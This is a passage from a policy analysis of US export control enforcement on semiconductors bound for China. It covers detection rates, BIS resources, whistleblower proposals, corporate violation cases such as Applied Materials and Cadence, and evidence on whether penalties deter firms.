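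If no substitute is fair and the attorney general still refuses to disclose the information, the judge can dismiss a charge or the whole case. Prosecutors therefore try to prove the same facts in other ways. An intercepted call may lead agents to a warehouse, but at trial prosecutors will rely on the invoices, the shipping records and the freight forwarder's testimony. If that evidence doesn't exist, the government may have to give up the prosecution or expose its source.

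Problems with evidence hampered prosecutions in the Khan cases. In 2006 a German court halted the trial of Gotthard Lerch, an engineer accused of helping Libya, because of problems with the disclosure of evidence. He was convicted at a second trial in 2008. In Switzerland, the government shredded much of the evidence against Tinner, his brother and his father in 2007, saying that the files contained nuclear weapon designs. Critics suspected that it also wanted to protect the family's dealings with the CIA. The three accepted a plea deal in 2012 that sent none of them back to prison.

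Instead of prosecuting, officials can refuse a licence, ask an ally to stop a ship, or put the buyer on the Entity List, which requires reasonable cause rather than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Prosecution counts therefore leave out some of the violations that governments detect.

### Accusing the wrong person

The search for illegal transfers can also harm innocent people. In May 2015 armed FBI agents arrested Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University, at his home. Prosecutors accused him of sharing with colleagues in China the design of a "pocket heater", a device for making superconducting films. They charged him with wire fraud rather than an export offence, alleging that he had broken an agreement with the device's owner.

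Xi's lawyers showed the emails to other physicists, including an inventor of the pocket heater, who explained that the emails described a different device. The government dropped the case that September. By then Xi had lost his position as department head and faced the possibility of decades in prison. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed part of his lawsuit against the government to proceed. The prosecutors could have avoided the error by consulting an independent expert before the arrest.

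Japanese investigators made a similar technical mistake in the Ohkawara Kakohki case. Judges repeatedly refused bail to one of the three men arrested, Shizuo Aishima, who developed cancer in detention and died before prosecutors dropped the charges.

In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and related offences. In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* found that 130 of the 148 people charged were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the 148, although some cases were still pending and many defendants were abroad. Critics objected that the programme had moved from prosecuting spying to prosecuting errors in researchers' grant applications, and that it encouraged investigators to treat ordinary scientific contact with China as suspicious.

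Matthew Olsen, then head of the National Security Division, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said his review had found no evidence that racial bias affected the department's decisions, but acknowledged that the initiative's name and the grouping of cases under it had created a harmful perception of bias. He also said that the threat from the Chinese government was real and that prosecutions would continue. His reply addresses prosecutors' motives better than the quality of their evidence. Xi's case began three years before the initiative, so ending it could not by itself prevent a similar case.

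False accusations also make detection harder. Investigators depend on scientists and engineers to report suspicious approaches, and people who are afraid of the FBI are unlikely to contact it. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers.

Even a good screening method will flag mostly lawful shipments if violations are rare. Suppose 100 shipments out of 100,000 are illegal, and a program flags 90% of the illegal ones and 1% of the lawful ones. It will flag 90 illegal shipments and 999 lawful ones, so someone will have to examine 1,089 shipments, of which about 8% are illegal.

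### Checks, staff and money

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. It carried out 1,786 of them after shipment and only 54 before granting a licence. BIS processes about 30,500 licence applications a year, so it made roughly one advance check for every 565 applications and can rarely confirm that a buyer is genuine before the goods leave.

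BIS officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. Kessler put the number of enforcement officials abroad in 2026 at 25. If that many officers did these checks, each would have completed about 65 in a year while also following up leads and working with local authorities.

The agency also reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures. Officials detain goods while identifying them, and many detentions end with the goods released. Both figures depend on how many shipments officers choose to examine, so an increase could mean more smuggling, more inspections or better targeting.

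BIS has grown from a small base. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, while its funding roughly doubled. Much of the recent money went to the controls on Russia and to a new office for technology supply chains. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and estimated its needs one year at a time. Without such a plan, it is hard to judge how many more agents BIS needs or where they would be most useful.

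The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, up from $235 million. The request would pay for about 290 more enforcement agents and 57 staff to work on leads and prosecutions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Kessler told Congress that his enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", a far bigger increase than this request would fund.

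Congress seems willing to provide most of the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* includes $414.2 million for BIS, 76% more than the year before. But the government is running on temporary funding until December 11, 2026, and Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) predicts another short extension into the new Congress. New agents will also need training before they can investigate a network of shell companies.

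More staff will achieve less if they can't search BIS's records properly. In 2002, the Commerce Department's inspector general told the agency to strengthen its plans for replacing a licensing database from the 1980s. CSIS researchers reported in 2022 that enforcement analysts still relied heavily on spreadsheets and ordinary web searches. In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald described BIS's technology as outdated and found it unclear how systematically the agency compares licences with carriers' tracking data and warehouse records, although it has the authority to do so. A shipment that never reached its declared buyer could therefore leave evidence in several files that no one compares.

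### The missing denominator

The detection rate is the share of violations that the authorities find. BIS can count the violations it finds, but it has no record of the ones it misses. If indictments rise by half, the detection rate may have risen, or it may have fallen because smuggling grew even faster.

The detection rate also depends on whether one counts only the shipments that officials intercept or also those they learn about later. Suppose each of a broker's shipments has a 2% chance of leading investigators to the broker. After 50 shipments, there is a 64% chance that they will have found the broker, and they may then learn of all the earlier sales from the account books. Officials might therefore intercept very few shipments but eventually learn about most of them. The risk of later discovery would help deter brokers who plan to stay in business, but not someone who plans to make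 one large sale and disappear.

When Epoch AI estimated how much AI computing power smugglers had moved to China, it assumed that authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of what smugglers diverted. The main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for this share, but a note gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%.

For Epoch's purposes, the lower bound matters more than the discrepancy. If investigators know of 100,000 diverted chips, a detection rate of 80% implies a true total of 125,000, and a rate of 60% implies about 167,000. At 25% the total is 400,000, and at 10% it is a million.

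Epoch's 25% figure was influenced by estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, and was not derived from export cases. Epoch considers fraud a closer comparison than drug smuggling because catching one offender can reveal earlier transactions. That is reasonable, but tax authorities audit some returns at random, which gives them evidence about people they had no reason to suspect, and BIS has no equivalent. A shell company in Hong Kong may also lack the auditors and shareholders that a listed company has.

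The corporate fraud figure matches an estimate by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, who used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 as a substitute for random audits. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look closely at the old accounts. The extra fraud that emerged suggested that only about a third is normally detected. Company takeovers might allow a similar study of export violations. Unicat's violations came to light after a new owner bought the company, and researchers could examine how often buyers discover violations that the government had missed.

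Epoch's rate includes diversion that only journalists have reported and allegations that no court has tested, so it also isn't the probability that a violator will pay a penalty. If investigators detect 25% of violations but penalise only half of the violators they find, the chance of a penalty is 12.5%. For a $1 million sale at a 40% margin, the current maximum fine would deter the seller if the chance of a penalty were 25%, but not if it were 12.5%.

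### Paying for tips

Congress may try to raise the detection rate by paying informants. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would offer a person whose original information led to a fine 10% to 30% of the amount collected. Foreign citizens could qualify, which matters because the people who know about a diversion often work for a distributor or freight forwarder abroad. An informant could report anonymously through a lawyer, though BIS might require a name before paying. The bill would also bar employers from punishing employees for reporting.

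BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. The bill generally bars awards for information obtained through certain compliance or audit jobs. Exceptions include people who have told a supervisor or the chief compliance officer and waited 120 days. The delay lets the company investigate and report itself, but a dishonest manager could use the four months to destroy records, although the bill has another exception for informants who reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation.

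A tip about a large company could earn tens of millions of dollars. Ten to thirty per cent of the Applied Materials penalty, for example, would be about $25 million to $76 million. The incentive to report the brokers who are hardest to catch is much weaker, because awards depend on the fines BIS collects and a shell company may never pay. A tip about Coastal, whose penalty BIS suspended, would have earned nothing. The bill bases awards only on fines, although its description of the programme's purpose also mentions forfeited property. A clerk who helped agents seize $10 million of smuggled servers might therefore receive no reward. Basing awards partly on forfeitures would correct this.

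The Senate passed the bill unanimously, according to Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) had approved a House version by 43 votes to 1 in April. Its sponsor, Congressman Tom Kean, also tried to attach the proposal to a larger bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). In early December 2026 the bill still appeared to be awaiting final passage, and it is not among the three chip measures Eastland lists for the annual defence bill.

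The Treasury has proposed its own whistleblower reward programme, covering money laundering and sanctions violations. According to Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program to Encourage Tips* (2026), it would not cover violations of the Commerce Department's export controls, though Mayer Brown (2026) notes that FinCEN could still pass tips to BIS. Someone who reported an illegal chip sale would therefore get no reward from the Treasury unless the sale also involved a sanctions or money-laundering violation, even if the tip helped BIS.

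Rewards would also bring in more weak and mistaken reports, which could lengthen BIS's backlog of leads unless the agency gets more people to read them. The bill would let BIS bar people who repeatedly submit reports it judges not credible.

### What would settle the rate

BIS could begin by publishing how many of its end-use checks fail. The enforcement summary in its annual report counts the completed checks but gives no failure rate. The State Department reports more about the results of Blue Lantern, its programme for checking exported weapons. Fewer than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. This figure does not measure how often buyers divert American weapons, because officials tend to check the transactions that worry them most and an unfavourable result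 can mean poor records rather than diversion.

Choosing some checks at random would remove the first problem. If BIS visited the declared users of 400 randomly chosen shipments and found that 20 had been diverted, it could estimate a diversion rate of 5%, give or take about two percentage points. It could then search its files to see how many of the 20 it already knew about. If it knew about five, the estimated detection rate would be 25%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Narrowing that range would require several years of checks, or a sample concentrated on goods and countries where diversion is common. BIS already does enough checks to set aside 400 a year, though each random visit would replace one to a buyer it had reason to suspect.

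Random checks of declared exports would miss goods that smugglers never declared. Researchers could estimate some of these by comparing two sources, a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose 60 smuggling networks appear in bank reports, 50 in customs records, and 15 in both. If the sources are independent, the total is about 60 × 50 ÷ 15, or 200. Together the sources contain 95 networks, which gives a detection rate of just under half. The true rate would be lower if the same careless smugglers tended to appear in both sources and the same skilled ones in neither.

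The government could also test how well it detects illegal exports. In 2009 GAO investigators used a fictitious company to buy sensitive items inside the United States, including the kind of spark gap that Karni had ordered. They then posted harmless dummy versions of several items to a country known for diversion, and nobody stopped the parcels. Sending a few hundred such parcels a year by different routes would show how often officers catch a simple attempt, and whether hundreds of new agents had improved that rate.

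## Why do firms with compliance departments break the rules?

People who favour large fines tend to see violations as calculated, while those who favour supervision and assistance see most of them as mistakes. Charging documents and settlements allow a partial test of these views because they often quote a company's internal messages. They can show who knew that a sale might need a licence, what the compliance staff did about it, and what the company or its employees stood to gain.

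In the best-documented cases, which neither description fits well, somebody who badly wanted a sale usually accepted a weak reason for thinking it lawful, and nobody with the authority to stop the sale checked.

### Applied Materials

Applied Materials knew the licensing system well. It had applied for more than 1,100 licences, over 100 of them for sales to SMIC between 2020 and 2022, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026). SMIC had bought 180 of the company's machines from 2016 to 2020 for about $1.4 billion, and most of those sales had needed no licence.

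In spring 2020 the company began preparing for the possibility that BIS would restrict sales to SMIC. Its Global Trade Group, which handled export compliance, discussed a "dual-build" process for ion implanters. The company would start building each machine in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and ship the partly built modules and the remaining parts to its Korean subsidiary. Workers in Korea would finish and test the modules and send them on to China.

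On September 25, 2020, BIS told Applied Materials it now needed a licence to ship the implanters to SMIC. The next day, a managing director at the subsidiary that makes them told employees to "go into hyper drive" on Korea. Applied Materials did apply for licences to ship directly from Massachusetts, but it pushed ahead with the Korean route while it waited. In January 2021, a managing director warned that competitors were "knocking on their door" and telling SMIC they could deliver at once. The first implanter modules left Korea in March, and the company had sent modules for 53 more machines by June 2022.

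The compliance staff came up with the theory that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products. They drew up a checklist and gave great weight to the hours of labour in Korea, although labour is irrelevant to the EAR's test of American content. The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff manually overrode the block when a shipment satisfied the checklist.

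Some of the facts are hard to explain as an innocent mistake. Applied Materials used the dual-build process only for SMIC, and it was expanding its Massachusetts plant to supply everyone else. Some modules went into storage in Korea and came out unchanged, so it is hard to argue that they were transformed there.

The 54 completed shipments were worth about $118 million. At a 40% margin they would have earned about $47 million, less than a fifth of the eventual $252.5 million penalty. But Applied Materials was also trying to keep SMIC as a customer. It expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in revenue if SMIC bought its implanters elsewhere, and put the cost of losing SMIC altogether at more than $1 billion a year. If that figure is revenue, one year of SMIC's business would have earned more than the maximum penalty at any margin above about 25%. This comparison overstates the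 incentive to break the rules, because the company might have kept some of the business lawfully. Still, a penalty based on the value of the illegal goods can be too small to deter a firm when those goods protect a much larger account.

BIS describes Applied Materials' error as a misunderstanding. It charged the company with making and attempting unlicensed shipments, but not with the separate violation of acting with intent to evade the rules. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) says the same evidence suggests active evasion, but notes that the government seems not to have brought criminal charges, despite issuing grand jury subpoenas.

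Both readings may be partly right, since the compliance staff could have sincerely believed their theory and still have adopted it because the company wanted to keep SMIC as a customer. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people who want something to be true look less hard for evidence against it. Applied Materials was already writing to BIS about licences for the same machines and customer, so it could easily have asked whether the Korean route needed one too.

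### Cadence

At Cadence, the compliance officer gave the right advice, but the sales staff worked around it. On February 18, 2015, the day BIS put the National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List, the officer emailed colleagues that sales to the university would need licences. The officer also trained sales employees in China and, in at least one session, told them to report any customer with direct links to the Chinese military or an address at a prohibited destination.

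The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) describes how some of those employees instead concealed information about the customer. In May 2015, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC, short for Central South CAD Center, in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016, an account executive and a professor at the university agreed to keep doing business under the CSCC name. In October 2019, a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly report that linked the customer to the People's Liberation Army and send out a version without the reference.

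Between 2015 and 2020 Cadence exported about $45.3 million of hardware, software and chip designs to the university. The account executive had a strong personal reason to protect the account, because commissions potentially linked to CSCC made up almost half of that employee's pay in 2020. For the three more senior sales employees in the plea agreement, the share was between 0.47% and 1.44%, so commission alone does not explain why they went along with the exports. They also had sales quotas to meet.

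The arrangement lasted until mid-2020, when BIS tightened its rules on military buyers and Cadence's compliance staff reviewed the company's Chinese customers. They found no public record that CSCC existed. Cadence's files listed contacts with university email addresses and showed that technicians had installed its hardware on the campus. Cadence stopped dealing with CSCC that September. It would probably have found much of this evidence if it had searched the same files five years earlier.

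Cadence then made a second mistake, this time with senior executives' knowledge. In October 2020 the head of CSCC complained to one of them about losing access to Cadence's products and wrote that CSCC was "effectively" Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. The executive forwarded the message to others and pointed out that competitors were still selling to CSCC. Cadence confirmed that Phytium was a legally separate company and obtained a signed assurance that its products were not for military use. It then let Phytium take over CSCC's contracts and transferred software and technology to it until February 2021, the month BIS sent Cadence a subpoena.

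Cadence did not report the violations in time to earn credit for disclosure. It agreed to criminal penalties of nearly $118 million and a BIS penalty of $95 million, but the two agencies offset part of what it owed. Crowell & Moring's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement* puts the net total at more than $140 million, or about three times the value of the exports.

### Seagate and Bosch

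When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule in August 2020, Seagate said publicly that it would go on selling disk drives to Huawei. It maintained that the EAR did not cover its foreign-made drives, and later told investors that it believed it had complied with the law, according to Export Compliance Daily. BIS held that the rule applied because Seagate's factories relied on equipment derived from American technology. International Trade Insights' *BIS Levies Record Penalty for Export Control Violations Related to Huawei Shipments* (2023) reports that BIS considered this equipment "essential" to the plants.

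BIS (2023) counted 429 violations by Seagate over about 13 months, involving more than 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion. From January 2021 Seagate extended over $1 billion in credit to Huawei, which let Huawei buy more drives than it could otherwise have bought. In March 2021 the two companies signed an agreement covering over five million drives.

Seagate's managers should have doubted their reading of the rule when their competitors stopped selling to Huawei. But the competitors' withdrawal also made the sales more attractive, because Huawei had no other supplier. BIS's announcement does not describe what Seagate's compliance staff advised, so it is unclear whether the staff misread the rule or managers overruled them.

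Bosch misread the same rule, though it had much less to gain. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), a compliance employee in Germany told the company's sensor subsidiary in August 2020 that the rule would not affect products with less than 25% American content. That threshold comes from a different test for foreign-made products.

Eight days later a supplier wrote to explain the rule. When Bosch sent back a vague assurance, the supplier warned that selling Huawei anything it had worked on might be illegal. Purchasing staff took no further action. An American compliance employee also asked the subsidiary which machines it used to make products for Huawei. An executive replied that the rule did not apply and that the team had no time because it was busy with a global chip shortage.

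Bosch had more than 400,000 employees, but for most of the period only one member of its American compliance team worked mainly on US export controls. The company's system blocked orders from Huawei, but compliance staff in Germany repeatedly released them, relying on the August 2020 advice.

In June 2023 another supplier refused to let Bosch sell its chips to Huawei, citing both the rule and Seagate's $300 million penalty. A compliance employee dismissed this as the supplier's "internal policy", and the sales continued for another 15 months.

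Bosch seems unlikely to have knowingly taken the risk, since its profit on the sales was tiny compared with its revenue of about $90 billion in 2024. But one episode looks less innocent. In May 2023 an employee forwarded guidance suggesting that the rule might cover the sensors. The subsidiary's managing director told the executive to make sure that the answers were "controlled by you". The executive asked to meet the employee in person, and BIS found no evidence that anyone pursued the question afterwards.

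### Lambda Research

Lambda, the optical software company, had no compliance department. According to The Legal 500, its chief executive and other senior staff knew from the news that BIS had put Huawei's Japanese subsidiary on the Entity List in 2019. They looked into the consequences mainly by reading press coverage and checking whether competitors were still selling to the subsidiary.

Lambda said an employee had emailed BIS in 2019 to ask about the sales, but the company had not produced the email. Apparently nobody followed up after the employee left. In September 2024 Lambda learned that a competitor had stopped selling to Huawei Japan after the 2019 listing. It did not end its sales or consult a lawyer until April 2025, and it notified BIS that July.

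Most of the 66 violations came from automatic updates. BIS treated each update as a separate export, so sending Huawei Japan 42 updates of one program and five of another produced 47 violations. Selling the same customer annual maintenance and USB keys that unlocked the software added 11 more. Seven violations involved updates sent to SiCarrier, a Chinese company that had bought its licences before BIS listed it in December 2024. The last was a sale to a university laboratory on BIS's Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose reliability BIS could not confirm. Lambda had not obtained the written statement that such a sale requires.

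Repeated screening could have caught the seven updates to SiCarrier, but Lambda would have learned nothing new from it about Huawei Japan, which accounted for 58 of the violations. Those 58 mostly reflect one decision, to keep Huawei Japan as a customer. Violation counts can therefore be misleading about why companies break the rules, since a program that updates monthly will produce more violations than one that updates yearly.

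The maximum penalty would be at least $24.7 million at the current fixed sum per violation. BIS imposed a $2 million penalty and suspended it for a year. Lambda will pay nothing if it commits no further violations, puts at least two trained people in charge of exports and completes an audit.

### What would have prevented them?

These cases suggest five causes, which often occur together. Applied Materials adopted a convenient reading of the law while under pressure to keep a customer. Lambda failed to rescreen one customer and to get advice about another. The table gives a judgement of how much each remedy would have helped.

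| Cause | Main examples | Larger fine | Better guidance | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient legal reading | Applied Materials, Seagate | Probably, if the firm had doubts | Yes, if the firm asked for it | No |
| Sales pressure | Applied Materials, Cadence | Partly, if managers also faced consequences | A little; faster licensing might help more | No |
| Staff who hide the customer | Cadence | Partly, by making the firm search its own records | No | Yes, for hardware |
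| Screening done only once | Lambda's updates to SiCarrier | A little | Yes | Yes, through an audit of customer lists |
| No compliance programme | Lambda, Coastal | A little | Yes | Rarely |

Fines are less effective when a firm has a convenient reading of the law and is unsure whether a sale is illegal. At a 40% margin, the maximum penalty deters a sale only if the firm thinks it has at least a 20% chance of paying. If BIS penalised only a quarter of violations, the firm would expect to profit unless it thought its reading was at least 80% likely to be wrong. It could therefore expect to profit from a sale it thought was probably illegal, although it would also risk criminal charges.

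Seagate sold openly, so BIS was almost certain to notice. Even so, a fine of about twice the profit would deter a company only if it thought its reading of the rule was at least 50% likely to be wrong. The legal maximum was about $2.2 billion and the profit was less than $150 million, so a company that expected to pay the maximum would have reason to refuse the sales if it saw even a 7% chance of being wrong. In a case like this, a credible threat of a much larger fine could have deterred the company.

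Larger fines also give companies more reason to check. If an outside legal opinion on the Korean route had cost $100,000, it would have been worth buying for even a 1 in 2,500 chance of preventing the $252.5 million penalty. The existing maximum was therefore already high enough to justify a second opinion, unless the company thought BIS was very unlikely to act. Larger fines also can't deter a company that has no doubts about what it is doing. The right people at Bosch heard about Seagate's penalty, but they were sure that it had nothing to do with them.

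Guidance could correct companies' honest misreadings of the law and make convenient ones harder to defend. Parts of the rules remain unclear even after the Applied Materials settlement. BIS says that further assembly and testing abroad does not make a partly built American machine foreign when the work involves "little or no" foreign parts. According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty On Applied Materials, Rejects Customs' Substantial Transformation Test*, this gives companies little help in deciding what counts as a foreign product. A company that added a fifth of the parts in Korea, for instance, still could not be sure. BIS could publish worked examples of such cases.

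Confusing rules are only a partial excuse, though. One of Bosch's suppliers explained the foreign direct product rule correctly 16 days after it took effect, and both of Seagate's competitors stopped selling. Applied Materials could have searched the EAR for "substantial transformation" and seen that the term does not appear there.

Sales pressure needs a different remedy, because the employee who wants the sale does not pay the company's fine. Cadence could have withheld commissions until compliance staff approved the customer, or reclaimed them after a violation. Consequences for individuals may also matter more than a larger penalty for shareholders. BIS notes that the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the SMIC shipments no longer work for Applied Materials. BIS could also reduce the pressure by deciding licence applications faster. A quick refusal would have removed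 one reason for using the Korean route, which was that SMIC might not wait for an answer, but it would not have made the route less profitable.

Of these cases, outside verification would have helped most with Cadence. Technicians installed the hardware on the university's campus, at addresses that did not match those on CSCC's purchase orders. An inspector who asked to see the equipment would have been taken to a military site or refused access, and even a refusal would have been informative. But Cadence's own employees had already been there, so the company could have found the problem by comparing its installation records with its orders. An inspection would have revealed less about the software, which users could download anywhere.

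The other companies sold to customers whose names were in their own files. Applied Materials' shipping containers carried documents naming SMIC as the customer and China as the destination. Coastal sold its brushes mainly through distributors, but Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles with Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026) reports that Coastal sometimes shipped them directly to the two listed Chinese factories. These companies would have learned nothing new by checking where the goods ended up. Such checks are more useful when someone disguises the destination, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

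Assistance would most help companies with no compliance programme. Coastal and Lambda each needed someone who knew that even uncontrolled products can require a licence. Fines matter more in Lambda's case, because its managers knew Huawei Japan was on the Entity List and might have consulted a lawyer before 2025 if they had feared a larger fine.

### What settlements leave out

Lawyers negotiate the wording of settlements. Companies have good reason to claim ignorance, and BIS may accept a milder description in exchange for an admission that spares it the cost and risk of a hearing. The description of Applied Materials' motives could therefore reflect the negotiations as well as the evidence.

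Legal labels don't separate deliberate violations from careless ones. Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, an American company, admitted passing more than 1,500 power controllers and other samples to Huawei through its Chinese facility. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fines US Chip Firm $4.25M for Illegally Forwarding Product Samples* (2025) reports that the company had "reason to know" of the problem in 11 of its 15 violations. The phrase covers both a manager who knew the transfers were illegal and one who ignored an obvious warning.

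Published cases are also a biased sample of violations. BIS handles many small mistakes with warning letters, whose details it generally keeps private, so settlements probably understate how often firms make simple errors. They omit companies that successfully hide their sales, so they understate deliberate violations too. Nobody knows which omission is larger. The current sample also overrepresents cases involving China and chips, because BIS has prioritized those cases.

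The published record also lacks some evidence held in China. Cadence gave investigators records from outside China, and prosecutors reduced its credit for cooperation partly because it had failed to obtain some employees' communications. If the missing messages come from the places where sales staff deal with forbidden customers, the published record may make companies look more confused and less dishonest than they were.

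BIS could learn more from the files it already has, since each self-disclosure should include an account of what went wrong. Researchers with access to several hundred disclosures, and to the cases that ended in warning letters, could record who knew about the problem, whether compliance staff had approved the sale, and how much the customer was worth to the firm. They would still see only the violations that firms reported or BIS found. Random audits would fill part of that gap, particularly if auditors could read sales staff's messages as well as the export paperwork.

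Mistakes that cost a company money would be especially useful for judging whether confusion explains its violations. Suppose auditors identify 200 sales that were hard to classify, half of which needed a licence. If the firms were merely confused, they should make about as many mistakes in each direction, perhaps 20 unlicensed shipments and 20 needless licence applications or refused sales. If the auditors instead found 35 unlicensed shipments and only 5 needless applications or refusals, something besides confusion would be pushing firms towards shipping.

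A firm with a compliance department may ship without a required licence out of habit, because its products rarely need one, or for profit. Comparing shipments to large and small customers would help to distinguish the two explanations. Habit should affect both groups about equally, while a profit motive should produce more unlicensed shipments to the most valuable customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security already has part of the data, since it returns an application without a decision when the exporter did not need a licence.

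Researchers could also compare how firms responded to the same rule. The August 2020 rule affected three disk-drive makers. Two of them stopped selling to Huawei, while Seagate continued. If BIS obtained the dated legal advice that all three received, it could see whether Seagate's lawyers disagreed with the other firms' lawyers or whether Seagate's managers had decided to keep selling before they asked for advice.

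## Do penalties change what firms do?

A firm that weighs profit against risk should break fewer rules when penalties grow. It is hard to test whether real firms behave this way, because undetected violations leave no public record. Researchers rely on indirect evidence, mainly trade figures and share prices. Most researchers study economic sanctions rather than export controls, partly because OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions agency, has published its penalties against companies since 2003.

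### Trade after a penalty

If penalties deter firms, trade with sanctioned countries should fall after OFAC imposes one. Early and Peterson (2022), in *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?*, tested this on American trade from 2003 to 2015. They knew of no earlier statistical study of how particular enforcement policies affect companies' behaviour. They expected penalties against both American and foreign companies to reduce trade, and larger or more frequent penalties to reduce it further. They found that enforcement reduced American trade with sanctioned countries "in numerous ways".

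Early and Peterson (2024) also found, in *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, that US penalties were associated with significant declines in trade between other countries and the targets of US sanctions. These declines appeared even when OFAC had not penalized a company from either trading country. For example, a penalty against a French bank might precede a fall in trade between Japan and Iran.

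General deterrence would produce this pattern, since the firms that cut their trade were not the ones OFAC had punished. But Washington may also impose more penalties when it is tightening the sanctions themselves or pressing its allies to tighten theirs, and trade would then fall even if no exporter had heard of the penalties. The 2024 paper reports its result as a correlation.

A larger problem is that both studies measure recorded trade, much of which is lawful, and smugglers do not report their shipments accurately. Suppose a sanctioned country openly imports $100 million of permitted goods a year and another $10 million through smugglers. A large penalty might scare lawful exporters into cutting their sales to $80 million, and smugglers might raise theirs to $15 million because they face less competition. Recorded trade would fall by 20%, while illegal trade would rise by 50%.

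Something similar seems to have happened after Western governments sanctioned Russia. Li, Li and colleagues found in *To Comply or Not to Comply* that multinationals based in the sanctioning countries sold fewer sanctioned products to Russia but more to countries friendly to Russia. Firms that exported more to the sanctioning countries complied more, as one would expect if they feared losing those markets.

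### Giving up lawful customers

Companies that abandon lawful business to avoid any chance of a violation are over-complying, or "de-risking". Early and Peterson argue that American enforcement has contributed to this. The US government may count over-compliance with sanctions as a success, because it does more damage to the target's economy. Export controls, however, are meant to keep particular goods from particular users, so turning away a harmless customer loses a sale without serving that purpose.

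Over-compliance also happens under export controls. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (*Securing Technological Leadership?*, 2024) studied American companies with Chinese customers that BIS had added to its Entity List, Military End-User List or Unverified List. They compared each supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had no newly listed customer, and followed both groups from three years before the listing to three years after.

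The affected suppliers ended more relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that BIS had not listed. Terminations with unlisted customers rose by 50% to 75%, and the number of new Chinese customers fell by 60% to 68%. Suppliers may have feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods to a listed one, or that BIS would list that customer next. The affected suppliers and the comparison group had followed parallel trends and diverged only after the listings, which makes it more likely that the listings caused the change.

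The data come from company filings, press releases, news reports and similar public sources, so they would miss a customer hidden behind an alias by sales staff, as happened at Cadence. The main estimates also leave out 17 of 156 affected suppliers because a later listing had hurt their share prices more than the first one. Crosignani and colleagues report similar but less precise results when they include those suppliers.

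These findings show that established firms respond strongly to legal risk, at least in their declared business. They do not show how much of that response depends on fines, because the suppliers were reacting to a new rule about a customer, not to a punishment. A firm might drop a listed customer because it fears a penalty, because it wants to obey the law, or because its bank insists. To separate these motives, researchers would need to compare how suppliers responded to listings when BIS was fining heavily and when it was not.

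### What shareholders lose

Researchers can use share prices to measure a penalty's full cost to a company. In an event study, they first estimate how a share normally moves with the market. They then calculate the "abnormal return", which is the share's actual return minus the return predicted from the market's movement. If a share normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and it falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, the abnormal return is −1.8%.

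*An Exploratory Examination of Export Control Act Violations* (Wiggenhorn, Gleason and Sukhwani, 2014) applied this method to 75 violations by listed companies, announced between 1995 and 2010. The average abnormal return over the three days around the announcement was −1.15%. For a company worth $10 billion, that would be a loss of $115 million, more than any fine BIS imposed in those years.

The loss fell mostly on companies whose violations involved countries ranked more corrupt than the median in Transparency International's index. Their shares lost 2.71%, while the shares of companies that had dealt with less corrupt countries barely moved. Two years later, the first group had lost about 16% relative to similar shares, and the second had gained about 28%. Breaking export rules is unlikely to have raised a company's value by 28%, so the two-year figures probably reflect other differences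 between the groups. Investors also reacted more strongly after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

Some of the numbers are inconsistent. The three-day results before and after September 2001 average −0.74% when weighted by the number of violations, and the results for more and less corrupt countries average −1.62%. Both should equal the overall figure of −1.15%. Wiggenhorn and colleagues also give the companies' average market value as about $28 million. At that value, a 1.15% loss would be about $324,000, less than today's maximum fine for a single small violation. If they meant billions, which seems likelier for companies on the main American exchanges, the loss would be about $324 million.

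Even if it were accurate, the 1.15% figure would not measure deterrence. When a company admits an illegal export, investors subtract the fine, the legal bills and the profit on sales it can no longer make from their estimate of its value. Its shares could fall by that much even if neither the company nor its competitors changed anything else.

Obeying the rules can also be expensive. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers lost about 2.5% of their market value when BIS listed one of their customers, or $857 million for the average supplier. Investors seem to have taken the loss of a Chinese customer at least as seriously as news of an export violation, and a manager could reasonably do the same. The comparison with Wiggenhorn's 1.15% is rough, though, because the periods and companies differ.

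### When does anyone notice?

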